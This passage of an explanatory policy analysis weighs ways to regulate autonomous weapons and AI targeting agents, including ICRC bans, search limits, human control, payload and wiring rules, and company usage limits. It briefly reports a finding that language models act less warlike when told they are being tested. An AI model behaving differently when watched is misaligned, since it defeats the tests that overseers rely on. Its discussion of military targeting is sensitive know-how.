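| No weapons aimed at people | Yes | No | No |
| Only targets that are military by nature, in a small area for a short time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meaningful human control | Yes | Probably | No, on most definitions |
| Minimum size or payload | Depends on the limit | Depends on the limit | No |
| Onboard computer kept apart from the firing circuit | Partly | Partly | No |
| Controls on mass production | No | Only indirectly | No |

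None of the six would clearly have prevented the strike at Minab, which had by far the most deaths. People approved the target there and the missiles hit where they were aimed, so preventing another such strike requires regulating target lists and the software behind them, as well as weapons.

### No machines that hunt people

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile (the set of sensor readings that sets off an attack) represents people. Much of the wording comes from the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel landmines. Stuart Russell also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

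This rule fits the argument well, because it forbids the jobs that software is worst at. A drone that may attack only tanks never has to judge whether a man with one hand raised is surrendering. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which machines could attack people without a serious risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would get hold of such machines.

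Inspectors could look for the target profile in a captured drone, as Ukrainian experts did after the Zaporizhzhia strike, but encryption would usually stop them. A pattern of strikes might be easier to detect. If dozens of drones with no radio link and no cable kill soldiers on foot, somebody is probably breaking the rule.

A country fighting off an invasion might object that the ban would deny it a weapon against its invaders. It could still use piloted drones, but not where jamming is heavy, which is where it would most want autonomy. The landmine treaty lends this worry some support, since five countries that border Russia decided in 2025 to leave it, though more than 150 others have stayed. The ban would also not protect the driver of a truck, because the target profile would represent the truck.

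### Limits on targets, area and time

The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, whose status doesn't change from one hour to the next. A bus full of soldiers can be a lawful target, but it may no longer be one by the time the drone arrives. The rule would have prohibited autonomous attacks on the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, whatever the fuel was for.

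The ICRC has also recommended limits on where and for how long such weapons may search. These help because the chance of meeting something the designers didn't expect grows with both. Suppose, as an illustration, that in every 10 square kilometres a harmless vehicle that looks like the target turns up once an hour. A drone that searches 2 square kilometres for 15 minutes would meet this many on average:

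2 × 0.25 ÷ 10 = 0.05

A drone that searches 50 square kilometres for six hours, as long as the Harpy can stay in the air, would meet:

50 × 6 ÷ 10 = 30

The second drone needs to be 600 times better at telling the vehicles apart to make the same number of mistakes. A short search also leaves less time for a ceasefire to begin or a clinic to open. The limits therefore prevent many of the mistakes that better software would prevent, and armies can apply them to software they already have.

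Checking is difficult because a soldier can change a drone's limits in its settings just before launch. States could require the launching unit to keep a sealed copy of each drone's instructions, since a copy on the drone would usually be destroyed with it. Investigators could open the sealed copy after a civilian death, but only if the government were willing to hand it over.

The limit on target type would also hamper armies a lot. Much of a modern army travels in ordinary trucks and sleeps in ordinary houses, and an enemy would use more civilian vehicles if it knew that autonomous drones spared them. Time limits would hamper armies less, since small attack drones run out of battery quickly anyway.

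### Meaningful human control

Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control" but don't agree on how much control that means. At a minimum, a person should know enough about an attack to judge it and should be able to stop it. Most governments can accept something like this, largely because each can interpret it differently.

The definition of an autonomous weapon is similarly open to interpretation. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the CCW's expert group (GGE on LAWS), describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a person's intervention. A government could read the "and" to mean that the system must do all three on its own. In Zaporizhzhia, people chose the petrol station and the type of object, so Russia could argue that the software did not do all of the identifying and selecting.

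Human control answers the argument only if the person adds judgement that the software lacks. The crew that approved the shot at the British Tornado in 2003 didn't, and an operator who approves 80 targets an hour may not either. Armies could test this as airport security services test screeners, by projecting pictures of imaginary weapons into X-ray images of real bags to see whether they notice. In exercises, an army could slip known schools and clinics into the target lists that reviewers see. If a reviewer with 45 seconds per target approves 18 of 20 planted mistakes, the control isn't meaningful. Outsiders would have to trust the army to run the test honestly, though.

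A more basic problem is that jamming can cut a drone's link to its operator. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that once this happens, only what people did before launch can count towards liability. A commander who never saw the victims is unlikely to have had the intent that international criminal law requires. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for states that use unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them, which the expert group's report leaves out.

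Making companies liable would help with the problem of who pays for mistakes, because the people who can fix the software would bear some of the cost. But foreign courts could do little about a Russian state arms programme. In democracies, a manufacturer would probably ask its government to cover the risk, and taxpayers would end up paying.

### Size, wiring and factories

Russell has suggested several physical rules that are easier to check than judgement. They respond mainly to his worry about millions of cheap weapons.

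One possible rule follows the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which governments renounced explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams. An ordinary bullet could already put a soldier out of action, so a bullet that exploded only made the wound worse. Larger shells stayed legal because armies used them against equipment and groups. A modern version would set a minimum size or explosive payload for autonomous weapons, making them too bulky and expensive to use in huge numbers against individuals.

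The effect could be large. A million drones of 250 grams each weigh 250 tonnes, or about ten lorry loads. At 20 kilograms each, they would weigh 20,000 tonnes and need about 800 lorries. Both drone weights are invented for illustration. An inspector could use scales to check compliance.

But a minimum payload could make each mistake worse, because a bigger explosion kills more bystanders. It also wouldn't help the weapon choose the right target. And if the rule exempted piloted drones, as it would have to for Ukraine to accept it, an army could buy small piloted drones and add a $150 guidance module later.

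Russell's wiring proposal is meant to prevent remotely piloted weapons from being converted into autonomous ones. The onboard computer would have no physical connection to the firing circuit, so only the operator could set the weapon off and no software update could make it autonomous. Inspectors could check this by opening a sample of the weapons at the factory. Fibre-optic drones show that a pilot can stay in control even under heavy jamming. However, many attack drones destroy their targets by flying into them, so software that steers them already has much of the power that the separation is meant to deny it. A workshop could also connect the computer to the firing circuit after the inspectors had left.

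Russell uses the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, as a model for rules on mass production. Its members declare factories that handle more than set amounts of certain chemicals, international inspectors visit some of those factories, and chemical firms look out for suspicious customers. A similar treaty for drones could require governments to declare large production lines and sellers to report bulk orders of key parts. The convention has a good record overall, since its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023, but Syria continued to use chemical weapons after it joined.

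Drones would be harder to control than nerve gas. The small computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone has many civilian uses, and a factory for piloted drones looks the same as one for autonomous drones. Drones also have more military value. No major army in 1997 relied on nerve gas to hold a front line, whereas Russia and Ukraine each build drones by the million. Reports of bulk orders won't stop a state at war from assembling ten thousand drones, though they might stop an armed group.

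### Agents that never fire anything

An LLM-based agent can influence a strike without controlling a weapon, because it selects much of what people see before they approve an attack. Davidovic considers barring such agents from data fusion and battle management. A ban would answer her objection directly, because people or simpler software would again assemble the evidence.

She thinks it unrealistic, because the features that threaten human judgement are also the ones armies want, and they are most useful in these two jobs. A government would also find it nearly impossible to check whether an enemy was complying, because a map of targets looks the same whichever software drew it, and an update could add a language model overnight.

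A rule about the software around the agent is more likely to work. Atman plans to choose its heart patients' drugs by fixed criteria rather than with a language model. An army could similarly let an agent read reports and suggest targets, while ordinary code enforced the list of forbidden sites, the boundaries of the operation and a maximum age for intelligence. If that code had rejected every target that hadn't been checked against new images in the past 90 days, planners would have had to look at the Minab site again before attacking it. They might still have missed the school, although its playground was visible in satellite images.

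The agent should also have to list the evidence it left out, so that a reviewer could spot an omission like the missing alibi in Davidovic's story about the prosecutor. A reviewer with less than a minute wouldn't read the list, but investigators could. Fixed code can refuse a target near a hospital, but it can't judge proportionality, such as how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in an attack on a bridge.

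Certifying the agent itself would be harder. Chupilkin found that models become less warlike when told they are being tested, so examiners would have to disguise their tests. They would also have to repeat each test, because models often give different answers to the same question about escalation.

### Limits that companies set

Companies can impose rules without waiting for a treaty. Anthropic did so when it refused the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of Claude, but by June the Pentagon's Maven system was also using Grok.

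The Pentagon reasonably argues, on principle, that an elected government, not a software supplier, should decide how its forces fight. But a company is free to decide what it sells. And "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does, while in Geneva the US government was helping to block new law on autonomous weapons.

In practice, a company's limits on how its models are used depend on what it can see and on what its competitors will sell. Dario Amodei said he didn't know what part Claude had played in the Minab strike, so Anthropic apparently couldn't check how its customer had used the model there. It can see more on ordinary accounts, where it caught freelancers using Claude Code for a drone swarm, but by then they had loaded some of their software onto circuit boards. The contract terms that the presidential memorandum calls for would weaken suppliers further.

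Limits set by AI companies also cover only part of the problem. A drone that recognises vehicles can run on a small vision model that no large AI company supplies. The limits make more sense for agents that make plans and sort intelligence, because few companies make the strongest language models. If only one of them refuses a use, the main effect is that another company gets the contract. If all of them refused the same uses, an army would have to settle for a weaker model or train its own.

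### What armies could borrow from medicine

Armies could copy some of medicine's safeguards without a treaty.

Staged trials, like Utah's, would be the easiest to copy. An army could begin by letting software choose targets silently while a pilot flies the drone and makes the real decision. It could then let the software attack where there are almost no civilians, and move to harder places only if the record stayed good. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one choice in 1,000 is wrongful, testers would need a run without any wrongful choices of about this length:

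3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000

At the rate Ukraine was using FPV drones in 2025, its pilots would produce 3,000 comparisons in about half a day. Judging them would take much longer, because the pilot and the software see the same video and both could miss a family behind a wall. Utah's reviews have the same limitation. For the drone strikes, someone would have to check a sample of the sites by other means, and many of those sites would be behind enemy lines.

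If armies had to publish error rates, they would have to say what they count as an error. The most useful figure would be the share of attacks that hit the wrong people or objects, because a weapon can detect 90% of its intended targets even if most of its victims are civilians. Armies have a good reason to keep some results secret, because an enemy that learns a weapon can't recognise trucks in fog will move its trucks in fog. An overall rate of wrongful hits reveals much less, and an army could publish it a year late or show the details only to legislators with security clearance.

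An honestly reported error rate could still mislead if conditions have changed since the test. A retinal screening system that works in May will probably work in June, because nobody is trying to fool it, but a weapon's error rate can double in a week if the enemy finds a good decoy. Each error rate would need a date and a description of the test conditions, and the army would have to repeat the tests whenever the enemy changed its methods.

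Incident reports depend on somebody noticing the harm. After a medical error, the patient, a relative or another doctor can complain. After a strike on enemy territory, the attacker can't interview the witnesses and may not believe them, and the enemy has a motive to invent civilian deaths. The International Committee of the Red Cross could perhaps pass reports between the two sides, since it already raises suspected violations privately with warring governments. That would help engineers correct a fault, but the public would learn nothing.

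A recall is especially valuable for software because every copy has the same flaw. Just as Waymo paused its freeway rides but not its whole service, an army could switch off a drone's ability to choose targets and keep flying it with pilots. The army would be reluctant to do so during a battle, especially where jamming made piloted drones useless. A rule that suspended the software after any civilian death would also give the enemy a reason to cause one, for example by putting a decoy beside an occupied house. The army could reduce that incentive by letting independent investigators decide after they work out why the weapon attacked. Until they finished, though, it would have to choose between using a weapon that might be faulty and doing without it.
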